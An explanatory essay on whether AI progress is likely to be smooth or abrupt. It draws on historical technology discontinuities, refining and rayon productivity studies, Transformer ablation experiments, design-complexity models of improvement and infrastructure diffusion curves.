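Progress often speeds up after a sudden jump. From 1800 to 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years. A crude first version leaves many easy improvements to make. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since its progress has stayed smooth through several changes in the underlying technology.

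Major advances also tend to follow a less remembered period of fast progress, as penicillin followed the arsenic drugs. This may simply be because most of the cases come from two or three centuries in which technology as a whole was accelerating. Finally, experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some Manhattan Project scientists thought the bomb would fail entirely.

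If AI follows these patterns, an important new capability will first appear in a generally poor system while experts are still arguing about whether it is possible, and much better systems will follow quickly. As with the exception, though, the first version might already be powerful enough to be dangerous if it comes from a multi-billion-dollar government effort.

Readers of the post questioned whether AI belongs among these cases. One pointed out that the sample leans towards technologies that people had suggested as jumps, and that AI might develop more like computers or mobile phones, or consist mostly of scaled-up versions of existing systems. The post's author largely accepted the first point. The comparison relies on technologies that arrive at a definite moment, and there may never be a clear first version of an AI that changes the world. In that case, forecasters could not tell which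 system was the crude first attempt, so they could not use the pattern as a warning.

Another reader objected that anyone who chooses the metric and the time window after the event can make any history look smooth. Even a hard takeoff would look gradual if examined closely enough, as a chain of systems that each slightly improved on the last. This is a serious problem for claims that progress is always smooth in some metric. It is less of a problem for AI Impacts' counts, which use a fixed threshold and include many jumps, but the choice of metric still affects those counts, as the two results for nuclear weapons show.

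### How AI researchers use the record

AI Impacts uses the historical record to judge how likely a discontinuity is near artificial general intelligence. It starts from an "extremely low base rate" and finds no convincing reason to treat AI as an exception. That base rate predates the final results of its historical search. At the time, AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress.

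Several of the page's replies to arguments for a jump depend on the low base rate. One such argument is that a machine needs a minimum level of every skill before it can replace a person, so by the time it can do so, it will be far better than people at some of them. The page's reply is that one kind of system often replaces another, so if large jumps are rare, replacement must rarely cause them. The later cases weaken this reply by showing that replacement can cause large jumps, though it doesn't always. On the Atlantic, the telegraph and the aeroplane each replaced the ship, the missile then overtook the aeroplane, and all three produced jumps equal to centuries of earlier progress. The steamship also replaced the sailing ship on that route, but its first crossing didn't set a record.

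The AI Impacts page has a better reply to the argument that steady technical progress might suddenly make a system far more valuable once it crosses some threshold. If people can see that crossing the threshold will be very profitable, they should be willing to spend almost as much as they expect to gain to cross it early. The technical measure may then jump without a jump in value for money. The cost of nuclear weapons fits this reply, although AI Impacts calls the reply theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The reply also assumes that investors can see the threshold coming, but hardly any physicists thought nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before their use.

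*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, bases its safety strategy on a related assumption called approximate continuity. It holds that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. If so, researchers can test safety methods on each generation of systems and correct mistakes before the next. They can also prepare for the capabilities that might arise over the next few increases in scale, and leave much more powerful systems for later.

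Shah and colleagues think it very likely that they would have failed to foresee some major problem if AI went in one step from the chatbots of the time to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. They judge that AI progress does not appear to be that discontinuous. Their assumption sets no limit on how fast AI could improve. They find it plausible that AI will automate research and so speed up its own development, in which case capabilities could rise smoothly with inputs but still leave people very little time to react.

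The historical cases are an imperfect test of this assumption, because AI Impacts measured progress against time, while Shah and colleagues measure it against inputs. The nuclear bomb was a jump of thousands of years of progress, but it followed a huge increase in spending, so it would not contradict an assumption that holds only while inputs grow gradually. The superconductor of 1987 is harder to reconcile with the assumption. The discovery of the first ceramic superconductor in 1986 set off a rush of research, but that rush would have to have increased effort very greatly to explain 140 years of progress in one year.

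## Studies of how much large and small innovations contribute

A steady trend can come from hundreds of small improvements or from one large innovation that takes effect gradually, so looking for jumps in a metric can't show how much large and small innovations each contributed. To measure that, researchers have to divide total progress among the innovations behind it. Economists did this for oil refineries and rayon plants in the 1950s and 1960s, and computer scientists have recently done it for language models.

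### Inventing a process and improving it

Cracking splits the heavy molecules in crude oil into lighter ones that burn well in car engines. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) studied the nine cracking processes that refineries had introduced since 1913. He divided the history of each process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant. The beta phase covers all later improvement, including larger plants, advances borrowed from other industries and growing skill at running the equipment.

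Enos listed the labour, fuel, raw material and capital that a refinery using each of four of the processes needed to make enough petrol for a fixed amount of transport. The Burton process took 56 hours of labour in its first commercial plant in 1913, and 9.1 hours by 1922. Its successor, Tube and Tank, started out worse, at 12.3 hours, but took 4.4 by 1938.

Between 1913 and 1955, the labour required fell 140-fold. Enos's figures make it possible to separate the reductions within each process from the changes that came with each new one:

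| Input | Total reduction | From improving a process | From replacing a process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 140-fold | 34-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Fuel | 13-fold | 7.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Raw material | 3.9-fold | 3.8-fold | Almost none |
| Capital | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the total. Improving existing processes saved much more labour, fuel and raw material than replacing them did. The split is approximate because Enos had no figures for later improvements to the third (Houdry) process, so the table counts them as part of the switch to the fourth, fluid catalytic cracking. That switch, in 1942, cut the hours of labour from 4.7 to 0.8 and accounts for all the labour saved by replacement. The capital figures are not adjusted for inflation, which distorts them.

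Studies of costs and profits also suggest that later improvements contribute more than the initial innovation. Kline and Rosenberg report in *An Overview of Innovation* that Enos had studied four refining processes and found that introducing a process cut costs by an average of 1.5% a year, while later improvements cut them considerably faster. *Managing process innovation through incremental improvements* (1994) found that incremental improvements in refining earned more than the initial innovations.

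Some industries made great progress without any large innovation. According to Kline and Rosenberg, coal power became more efficient during the twentieth century through a series of minor changes, such as alloys that could withstand hotter steam, and most people would struggle to name any of them.

The economist Samuel Hollander had unusually good records for a similar study, *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965). DuPont gave him access to thirty years of detailed costs at its plants for rayon, an artificial fibre. He estimated how much economies of scale and various kinds of technical change had each contributed to the rise in productivity, and found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of it. Tremblay (1998), in *Informal Thinkering*, cites Hollander and Enos together as having shown that many minor changes can add up to more than the large, expensive ones.

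Tremblay then examined nine pulp and paper mills in Canada and India, spending five to ten days at each. Occasional large investments explained little of the difference in productivity growth between the mills. Much more came from continual small investments and from changes too minor for the mills to record as investments. But this comparison could miss a large innovation that every mill adopted, such as a new machine, because it could raise productivity everywhere without creating a difference between mills.

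These industrial studies support Hanson's claim that most progress comes from small improvements, although they cover mature industries, and Enos chose only successful processes. Dividing credit between an invention and its later improvements is also difficult. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* notes that fluid catalytic cracking was no more profitable than existing processes in 1942, and that it took fifty years of improvements to reach its potential. Those improvements depended on the original invention, so if the older processes were near their limits, the invention deserves some of the credit for the later gains.

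The refining history also supports Hanson's view that innovators rarely keep their lead. After the Houdry process proved useful, a group of oil companies led by Standard Oil of New Jersey set out to avoid its patents. They had fluid catalytic cracking ready within six years.

### Hanson's citation test

AI research might be lumpier than refining, as Yudkowsky argued with examples such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed using citation counts to check this. He assumed that larger advances attract more citations, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually unequal counts.

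The test relies on the fact that papers in most fields have nearly the same citation distribution once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and publication year. This distribution is close to lognormal, with most papers getting few citations and a small number getting a great many. If machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, its distribution should have a longer tail of heavily cited papers. Hanson expected that it would not, even for recent years, but he did not present the machine learning data.

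He later noted that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field and not on its size, which would weaken the test considerably. Suppose the best paper in one field is ten times as important as the typical paper, and the best in another is a thousand times as important. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper fifty times as often as the typical one, the citation curves will look identical. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations worked this way and wanted clear evidence before accepting it. He also suggested looking at the distribution of patent values, which would measure importance more directly.

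Citation habits are another reason to doubt the test. According to the research Hanson quotes, the common curve arises partly because researchers tend to cite papers that already have many citations. That habit could produce similar curves in every field, whatever the size of the underlying advances. A longer tail in machine learning would still be evidence of lumpiness, but an ordinary curve would be little evidence either way.

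### Removing innovations from a language model

AI researchers can remove an innovation from a model and retrain the model, which measures the innovation's effect more directly than counting citations does. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the algorithmic efficiency of language-model training rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, meaning that reaching a given level of performance came to require 1/22,000 as much computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used removal experiments to investigate this estimate.

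Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. They changed one component at a time, such as how it encodes word order or the rule for updating it during training, and measured how much computation the model needed to reach the same loss, its error in predicting text it had not seen. Most innovations improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, and the best by a factor of around two.

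Together, the innovations tested in the small experiments improved efficiency by 7.9 times. They included the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7 times, so the innovations partly overlapped. Including published estimates for better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time brings the total to about 76 times. The historical estimate is still about 290 times larger.

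### Why a large innovation can look small

The gap could arise if some innovations help large models much more than small ones. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, the largest with 29 million adjustable parameters. They fitted the same kind of curve to each:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant that depends on the type of network. The exponent α measures how quickly the avoidable part of the loss falls as computation increases. It was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for a Transformer with components typical of the first Transformers.

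The efficiency gain is the computation an LSTM needs, C_L, divided by the computation a Transformer needs, C_T, to reach the same loss. When the losses are equal,

A_L × C_L^(−0.067) = A_T × C_T^(−0.089)

Solving for C_L and dividing by C_T gives

gain = C_L / C_T = k × C_T^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ k × C_T^0.33

where k is a constant. If the two exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. Because they differ, the gain roughly doubles each time the computation increases tenfold.

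The gain estimated from the fitted curves is about 6 times for a Transformer trained with 10^15 operations, and about 130 times for one trained with 10^19. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the amount of compute Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, they calculate a gain of 1,309 times. A researcher who ran only the smallest of these tests would see an advantage that a few ordinary improvements could match, and would have little sign of how much it would grow with more compute. Some algorithms might even do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale, in which case nobody would discover their value without paying for large experiments.

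Innovations made to Transformers after 2017 changed the exponent only slightly, from 0.089 for the early version to 0.093 for one with modern components. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat those improvements as about equally valuable at every scale.

A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data also helped more at large scale. A 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. Following the earlier rule wasted little computation at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, but much more as training runs grew.

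Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to reconstruct the gain at the 2023 budget:

| Source of gain | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other innovations counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

Each share is calculated from the logarithm of the gain because the gains multiply. The first two rows combine to give the 1,309-fold gain above and account for 88% of the total logarithmic gain.

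These are extrapolations from very small models, and the total is sensitive to the fitted exponents. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction makes the total range from 485 to 35,860 times, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The calculation for the scaling rule assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

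The reconstruction also gives a gain 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Untested small innovations may account for some of the difference. If they accounted for all of it, Transformers and Chinchilla scaling together would still have contributed 72% of the gain, down from 88%.

### Computing power at the frontier

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studies 809 language models released from October 2022 to March 2025, instead of laboratory experiments. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training computation, release period and developer. It attributes the remaining variation in scores to the individual models.

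Computing power accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Between the first and last parts of the period, the training computation of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient. Growth in computation could account for the entire improvement at the frontier.

Efficiency mattered much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. By the study's estimates, Microsoft used computation about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek about 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. So individual developers have methods that others lack, which is some evidence of local progress, but these methods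 contributed little to the best scores.

The importance of computation in this study can be reconciled with the importance of Transformers in the other. Mertens and colleagues assume that an algorithmic innovation multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale, so if an innovation helps more as computation grows, they attribute the extra benefit to computation. The Transformer also appeared five years before their data begin, so its advantage was already part of the relationship between computation and performance. The 5,000-fold increase in computation would probably have improved performance much less if developers had still been training LSTMs.

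The two studies share an author, Neil Thompson of MIT, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. Neither study fully measures the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this switch was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training computation.

### Whether AI progress has been lumpy

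Most of the innovations in the language-model experiments were small, as Hanson expected. But he also expected even a large innovation to be a small part of total progress, and the Transformer accounted for a large part of the gain in efficiency. By that measure, AI progress has been lumpier than he expected.

His main claim, about whether AI is lumpier than other fields, is harder to assess. The nearest comparison in Enos's data is the labour saved in refining. Measured in logarithms, the switch to fluid catalytic cracking accounts for at most 36% of that saving, half the Transformer's share of efficiency gains. But one input in one industry is a weak basis for comparison, and Enos could not test whether an early process would have scaled badly.

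The Transformer's share also shrinks when the total includes computing power. Over about a decade, the computation used for training increased by seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the reconstructed efficiency gain added about three and a half. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for two and a half of these ten and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly a quarter. That is a large share for one innovation, but most of the increase came from larger budgets and better hardware.

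The Transformer also did not give one developer a lasting monopoly, because developers across the field adopted it. It was a large innovation, so it supports Yudkowsky's side on how lumpy progress is, but its wide adoption supports Hanson's side on how much developers share innovations.

A single large innovation of this kind can produce a steady rise in efficiency as training budgets grow, which can look like a stream of discoveries. The training budgets of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Under the formula above, that growth alone would increase the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs by about 60% a year. Gundlach and colleagues obtain a similar figure, 63%, for a modern Transformer. The same models would show no such growth if measured against another Transformer.

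The first step, from the LSTM to the Transformer, was still sizeable, making models about 77 times as efficient at 2017 budgets, or slightly more than six doublings. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months on average, so the switch equalled about four years of progress, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. That average includes the Transformer's own contribution, so if progress before 2017 was slower, the switch equalled more than four years of progress.

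Small innovations can also produce abrupt change. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which depended on many improvements that each added nothing to its explosive yield until the whole device worked. The size of individual innovations therefore does not reliably predict how smoothly performance will improve.

How smoothly innovations like the Transformer improve performance depends on computing budgets. If budgets stopped growing, the gains from the Transformer would stop growing too, and researchers would find it harder to discover the next algorithm of this kind. The Transformer appeared when budgets were small, so much of its value emerged over the following years as they grew. An algorithm with a similar advantage could bring more sudden gains today, because a developer that already had a very large budget could get most of the benefit in its first full-scale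 training run.

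## Mathematical models of improvement in designs with many interacting parts

Improving one part of a machine often means changing others. A bigger battery makes an electric car heavier, so the car needs stronger brakes and suspension, which add more weight. The bigger battery is worthwhile only if it improves the car overall. Hanson's argument assumes that the parts of a mind depend on each other in a similar way, but it gives no estimate of how much this should slow improvement.

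In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) worked out the effect by taking a model that its inventors had studied by simulation and simplifying it until they could solve it with algebra.

### Improvement by trial and error

The model treats a technology as a list of parts, which can also be steps in a production process. One step might be moving a box across a room, which a factory does first with a forklift and later, more cheaply, with a conveyor belt. Each part has a cost, and the technology's cost is the sum of them. A table called a design structure matrix records which parts are affected by a change to each part. Inventors then repeat four steps:

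1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find its cluster, which is the part itself and every part that depends on it.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each part in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if the cluster's total has fallen. Otherwise, go back to the old ones.

The simplest technology has only one part. Let its cost, c, lie between 0 and 1, and let every new cost in that range be equally likely. The chance that a new cost is lower than the current one is then c itself. A successful attempt lands, on average, halfway between zero and the current cost, so it saves c/2. The average progress per attempt is the saving multiplied by the chance of success:

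dc/dt = −(c/2) × c = −c²/2

Here t counts attempts. Starting from a cost of 1, the solution is c = 2/(t + 2), so after many attempts the cost falls in proportion to 1/t. (The exact average is 1/(t + 1). The shortcut gives about twice that because it squares the average cost instead of averaging the squared costs.)

Each success halves the remaining cost on average, however low the cost already is, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. Half of attempts succeed at a cost of 0.5, but only one in a hundred does at 0.01. Returns therefore diminish even though the model sets no lower limit on cost, because a random attempt is less likely to improve on a better design.

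Links between parts make improvement much harder. Suppose that changing any part affects d parts, including itself. An attempt succeeds only if the d new costs add up to less than the old ones. If every part costs a tenth of the maximum, an attempt succeeds 1 time in 10 when d is 1, 1 time in 50 when d is 2, and about 1 time in 940 when d is 4. If those costs halve, the chance falls to 1 in 20 when d is 1 and 1 in 15,000 when d is 4.

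The model also includes a number γ (gamma) for the difficulty of improving a single part. Halving a part's cost divides the chance of finding a still cheaper version by 2^γ. For a cluster of d parts, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd), and each success still saves a fixed share of the cost on average. With a constant B, this gives

dc/dt = −B × c^(γd) × c

Dividing both sides by c^(γd + 1) and integrating shows that c^(−γd) grows in proportion to t. In the long run, therefore,

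c ∝ t^(−1/(γd*))

where d* is the design complexity. It equals d when every part has the same number of links. The formula has the same form as Wright's law, with attempts in place of cumulative production. At γd* = 3, each doubling of attempts saves about 20%, the figure that early studies of Wright's law considered typical.

| γd* | Total attempts needed for a tenfold cost cut | Cost cut from ten times the total attempts | Saving from each doubling |
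|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as many | 10-fold | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 times as many | 2.15-fold | 21% |
| 6 | 1 million times as many | 1.47-fold | 11% |

Suppose inventors have made 100 attempts and want to cut the cost tenfold. They need 1,000 attempts in total if γd* = 1 and 100,000 if γd* = 3. If they automate their search and very quickly raise the total from 100 to 1,000, the cost falls tenfold when γd* = 1 but only 2.15-fold when γd* = 3. The tenfold fall would look like a sudden drop on a graph of cost over time.

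The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of parts. Because each attempt changes only one cluster, a design with a thousand parts needs more attempts than one with ten before its costs start falling at the long-run rate. After that, the two cost curves are equally steep if the designs' parts have the same number of links. Hanson's premise that improving one module matters less when there are more modules therefore holds in the model, but it doesn't determine the long-run rate. To draw a conclusion about that rate, he would need to show that many of a mind's parts have to change together.

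### Attempts and years

The model predicts a yearly improvement rate only when combined with an assumption about how many attempts researchers make each year. If they make the same number every year and γd* is 3, then after ten years' work, halving the cost again requires eight times the total attempts, which takes another 70 years. If cumulative attempts instead grow exponentially, costs fall exponentially, as under Wright's law, but at a third of the rate at which attempts grow.

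The evidence that effort drives progress in this way is mixed. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites a study of Second World War military products in which production experience and a separate trend over time contributed about equally to falling costs. It also cites a finding that performance can rise exponentially in fields where the number of patents does not. Patents are an imperfect count of attempts, but the finding suggests that a field's progress depends on more than its own effort.

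Ideas from other fields could be the missing factor. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee assume that inventors combine existing ideas from all of science and technology. Each new idea can then combine with others, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. A field's yearly improvement rate is

k = S × R / d

R is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, which is the same for every field, and d measures how many other parts a typical change affects. S depends on how strongly performance responds to a design variable such as size. For example, doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40%. In this version, doubling d halves the yearly improvement rate, but progress stays exponential even if the field's own effort doesn't grow. Complexity would then be a reason to expect AI to improve at a lower steady rate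 rather than stall.

### Bottlenecks

In real designs, some parts have more links than others, and the part that improves most slowly sets the long-run pace. A part can improve in two ways. Inventors can change it directly, or they can change another part whose cluster includes it. Its best chance comes from the smallest cluster that contains it. The design complexity is therefore

d* = the largest value, across all parts, of the size of the smallest cluster containing that part

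Suppose a device has a frame, a motor and a battery. Changing the frame affects only the frame, changing the motor also affects the battery, and changing the battery affects all three. The smallest cluster containing the frame has one part, and the smallest containing the motor or the battery has two. The largest of these sizes is d*, so d* is 2 even though the largest cluster has three parts. If engineers found a way to change the motor without affecting the battery, d* would rise to 3, because the battery could then improve only through its own cluster. This odd result arises because each link in the model also gives a part another chance of a favorable random draw. Cutting all the links would reduce d* to 1.

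McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-part designs 50,000 times each. In one, four parts tied for slowest, each with a smallest cluster of two. These four came to make up most of the cost, and because they improved at different times, the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, one part could improve only through a cluster of four, while no other part needed a cluster of more than two. The other parts became cheap until the slow one accounted for nearly all the cost. The total then stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever an attempt to improve the slow part succeeded. The third design had the same design complexity as the second, and so the same long-run rate of improvement, but two parts dominated its cost and its progress was less erratic.

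In the model, if γ is 1, a successful attempt on a cluster of four cuts the cluster's cost by a fifth on average, and one success in sixteen at least halves it. On the long-run trend for such a design, a saving of a fifth requires the total number of attempts to rise to 2.4 times its current level. An average drop therefore saves more than the trend would if the number of attempts doubled.

A cost curve shaped like a staircase may contain fewer discontinuities by AI Impacts' measure than it seems to, because some of each drop only makes up for the standstill before it. The same theory still predicts smooth progress for some designs and abrupt progress for others, so a forecaster who knows only that general intelligence depends on many interacting parts can't tell which to expect. The outcome also depends on how many parts are tied for slowest, and nobody has a reliable way to count them for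 AI.

The model covers only measures that add up across parts, as costs do, and performance on many cognitive tasks doesn't add up this way. An AI agent that plans well but can't notice its own mistakes may fail nearly every long task, and fixing that weakness could raise its success rate abruptly even if each skill improved smoothly. For such tasks, the model probably understates how sudden progress could be.

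### A test with patents

A direct test would be to calculate d* for many technologies and check whether those with higher values improved more slowly. This is difficult because researchers can't easily measure γ separately, and they have to use production, spending or time in place of the number of attempts. The value of d* also depends on whether they divide a car into a few large systems or thousands of parts. The same problem would arise with a language model, because its parts could be its parameters, its layers or the choices its developers made about training.

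Data are also scarce, because building a design structure matrix for a complex product means interviewing many of its engineers. When Basnet and Magee wrote *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017), they knew of only one available matrix for a technology with a measured improvement rate, so they looked for signs of interactions in the wording of patents instead.

Two researchers read 60 patents from five fields and noted words that tended to appear where inventors described side effects or conflicts between parts. From a list of 30, Basnet and Magee kept six: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They rejected "corrosion" because it was too specific to certain fields, and "problem" because inventors often used it to mean an opportunity. They then counted the six words in about 100 highly cited patents for each of 27 technologies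 and adjusted for text length.

Patents for aircraft, electric power transmission and flywheels used these words most often, and those for CT scanners, superconductors and MRI scanners used them least. Technologies whose patents used fewer of the words tended to improve faster, as the theory predicts. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count of these words was 0.56, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tries. In 20 randomly chosen groups of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

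A correlation of 0.56 means the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. Basnet and Magee attribute some of the rest to differences in how performance responds to size, and some to the crudeness of the word count. They left out genome sequencing because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the count was meaningless. The 20 groups are also weaker support than they seem, since they all come from the same 27 technologies and would share any bias in the method.

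A more basic weakness of the test is that slow progress could itself affect the wording of patents. Inventors in a field that has struggled with the same obstacles for decades may write more about preventing and overcoming them, whether or not the obstacles come from links between parts. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* found strong correlations between improvement rates and other patent measures, such as how often later patents cite a field's patents, but warned against treating those measures as causes of faster improvement. The word count also reflects the general level of interaction in a technology, so it can't identify the single worst bottleneck, which sets the pace in McNerney and colleagues' model.

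The patent test is therefore modest evidence that interactions slow improvement, but it provides no evidence about jumps. The 2020 survey that Magee co-wrote still describes the complexity of interactions as a conjectured cause of the differences in improvement rates between technologies.

### Searching with clues

Real designers don't choose new designs at random. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than their model by using science and experience, and that a more realistic search might change its predictions. Basnet and Magee give the example of the Wright brothers, who worked out how to control an aeroplane by borrowing ideas from bicycles, birds and windmills.

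Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings, to show how much a few clues can shorten a search. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. In the model's terms, the clicks reduce the number of parts that have to be right together from ten to one, although the combination is just as long.

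For AI, this objection suggests faster progress wherever feedback is quick and detailed. Training a neural network is an extreme case, because the training method calculates, rather than guesses, which way to adjust each of billions of parameters to reduce the error. Feedback on the design of the network and its training is poorer. The experiments with Transformers showed that a small test can badly underestimate how much an innovation will help a large model, so developers choosing between designs have fewer reliable signs of which is better.

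### Redesigning the links

The basic model keeps the links between parts fixed, but engineers can remove them. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its subsystems affect each other only weakly. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions within them. The temperature soon evens out within each room, but differences between rooms last for days, so in the short run each room behaves almost independently.

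Simon illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One builds stable units of ten parts, then combines them into larger units. The other builds no such units, so his unfinished watch falls apart whenever a phone call interrupts him. If the chance of an interruption is 1% each time a part is added, Simon estimated that the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. He didn't take the number seriously for biological evolution, but argued that systems made of stable units evolve much faster, which would explain why they are so common in nature.

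If a redesign cut γd* from 3 to 1, a tenfold improvement would require 10 times as much work instead of 1,000 times as much. Improvement would then speed up even if the redesign itself brought no immediate gain, so extrapolating the earlier trend would underestimate later progress.

Physics limits how far engineers can isolate the parts of a design from each other. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. Chip designers can isolate components because the signals between them carry very little power. A machine such as a jet engine has to transfer power efficiently between its parts, which ties their designs together, and its waste heat and vibration create further links. Designers also make single parts do several jobs to save weight. AI software processes information, so it is closer to the chip.

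Finding a good way to divide a design is also a search problem. In *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, Fogarty and Hoyle (2026) modelled inventors who change one component at a time and accept only improvements. The quality of each combination of components was random, so often no series of improvements led to the best design. Splitting the design into modules, improving them separately and combining the results could make the best design reachable, but only if the inventors tried enough ways of splitting it. A design with seven components can be split into modules in 877 ways. Trying up to six at random worked less well than searching the undivided design, while trying ten worked better. Real technologies are probably less random, so the exact number matters less than the finding that there is a threshold.

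Machine learning can make redesign easier. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) describes systems that learn their own modules and choose which to use, so engineers don't have to design every module by hand. When Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a language model, retraining adjusted the model's parameters to the change, whereas in an aircraft, engineers would have to redesign the affected parts themselves. The language model's components still interacted somewhat, since their gains partly overlapped, but most of the benefit did not depend on changing several components at once. This is evidence that design complexity is low in that part of AI research, at least for small models.

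Developers can also avoid a bottleneck without improving it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this argument about computational complexity, which concerns how quickly computing time grows with the size of a problem. Finding the shortest route through many cities can take an impossibly long time, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Developers can also change the problem, for example by putting markers on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees poorly to follow. Similar workarounds could let an AI system become very useful while one of its parts remains poor, although general intelligence requires good performance on unfamiliar tasks, for which nobody has prepared a workaround.

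### Searching faster

The model measures time in attempts, so costs fall faster when researchers make more attempts per year. Suppose researchers have worked at a steady pace for ten years and then become ten times as fast. In the next year they make as many attempts as in the previous ten, which cuts costs by 50% if γd* is 1 and by 21% if it is 3. If they instead become a thousand times as fast, the next year multiplies their total attempts by 101, and costs fall by a factor of 101 if γd* is 1 and about 4.7 if it is 3.

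High design complexity therefore weakens the effect of automating AI research but doesn't remove it. In the second case, a 4.7-fold improvement would have taken about a thousand years at the old pace.

These figures assume that every part of an attempt becomes faster, including testing whether it worked. AI agents can propose and program changes quickly, but some changes need a large training run before anyone knows their value, and testing a thousand times as many proposals would take far more computing power. Large teams also have to share what they find. Fogarty and Hoyle adapt a rule of thumb from software management that the effort of communication grows with the number of pairs of people who have to talk to each other. By that rule, sharing the results of ten searches takes 45 times as much effort as sharing the results of two. AI agents may communicate with less effort than people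 do, but if the effort still grows with the number of pairs, a thousandfold increase in agents would bring much less than a thousandfold increase in useful attempts.

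## Histories of infrastructure replacement

After someone invents a better technology, people still have to build it and retire what it replaces. This takes longest for infrastructure, which *The Long-Run Evolution of Infrastructure Services* (Goldsmith, 2014) describes as fixed in one place, slow to build, long-lived and expensive. Records of canals, railways and power systems go back as far as two centuries.

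These records measure how fast technologies spread, not how fast their performance improves, so they are most useful for judging how far AI's effects could lag behind its capabilities. They are also somewhat relevant to the capabilities themselves, because developers need data centres and electricity to train better models.

### The logistic curve

Arnulf Grübler, a researcher at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, found the same pattern in the spread of medieval monasteries, canals and cars. Growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows again as the total approaches its final extent. Grübler, in *Time for a Change*, describes this with a logistic curve:

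Y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−b(t − tm)))

Y is the amount in use in year t, L is the final extent, tm is the year when half of it is in place, and b is the steepness of the curve. If f is the share completed so far, Y/L, the formula becomes

f / (1 − f) = exp(b(t − tm))

The left side is the completed share divided by the share still to come. It is 1/9 when the process is 10% complete and 9 when it is 90% complete, so it has to rise 81-fold in between. The turnover time, which is the number of years from 10% to 90%, is therefore

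turnover time = ln 81 / b ≈ 4.39 / b

Going from 1% to 99% requires a 9,801-fold rise in the ratio of new to old, which takes 9.19 / b years, about twice as long as going from 10% to 90%. The first nine and last nine percentage points take more than half of that time. Going from 1% to 50% takes about as long as going from 10% to 90%.

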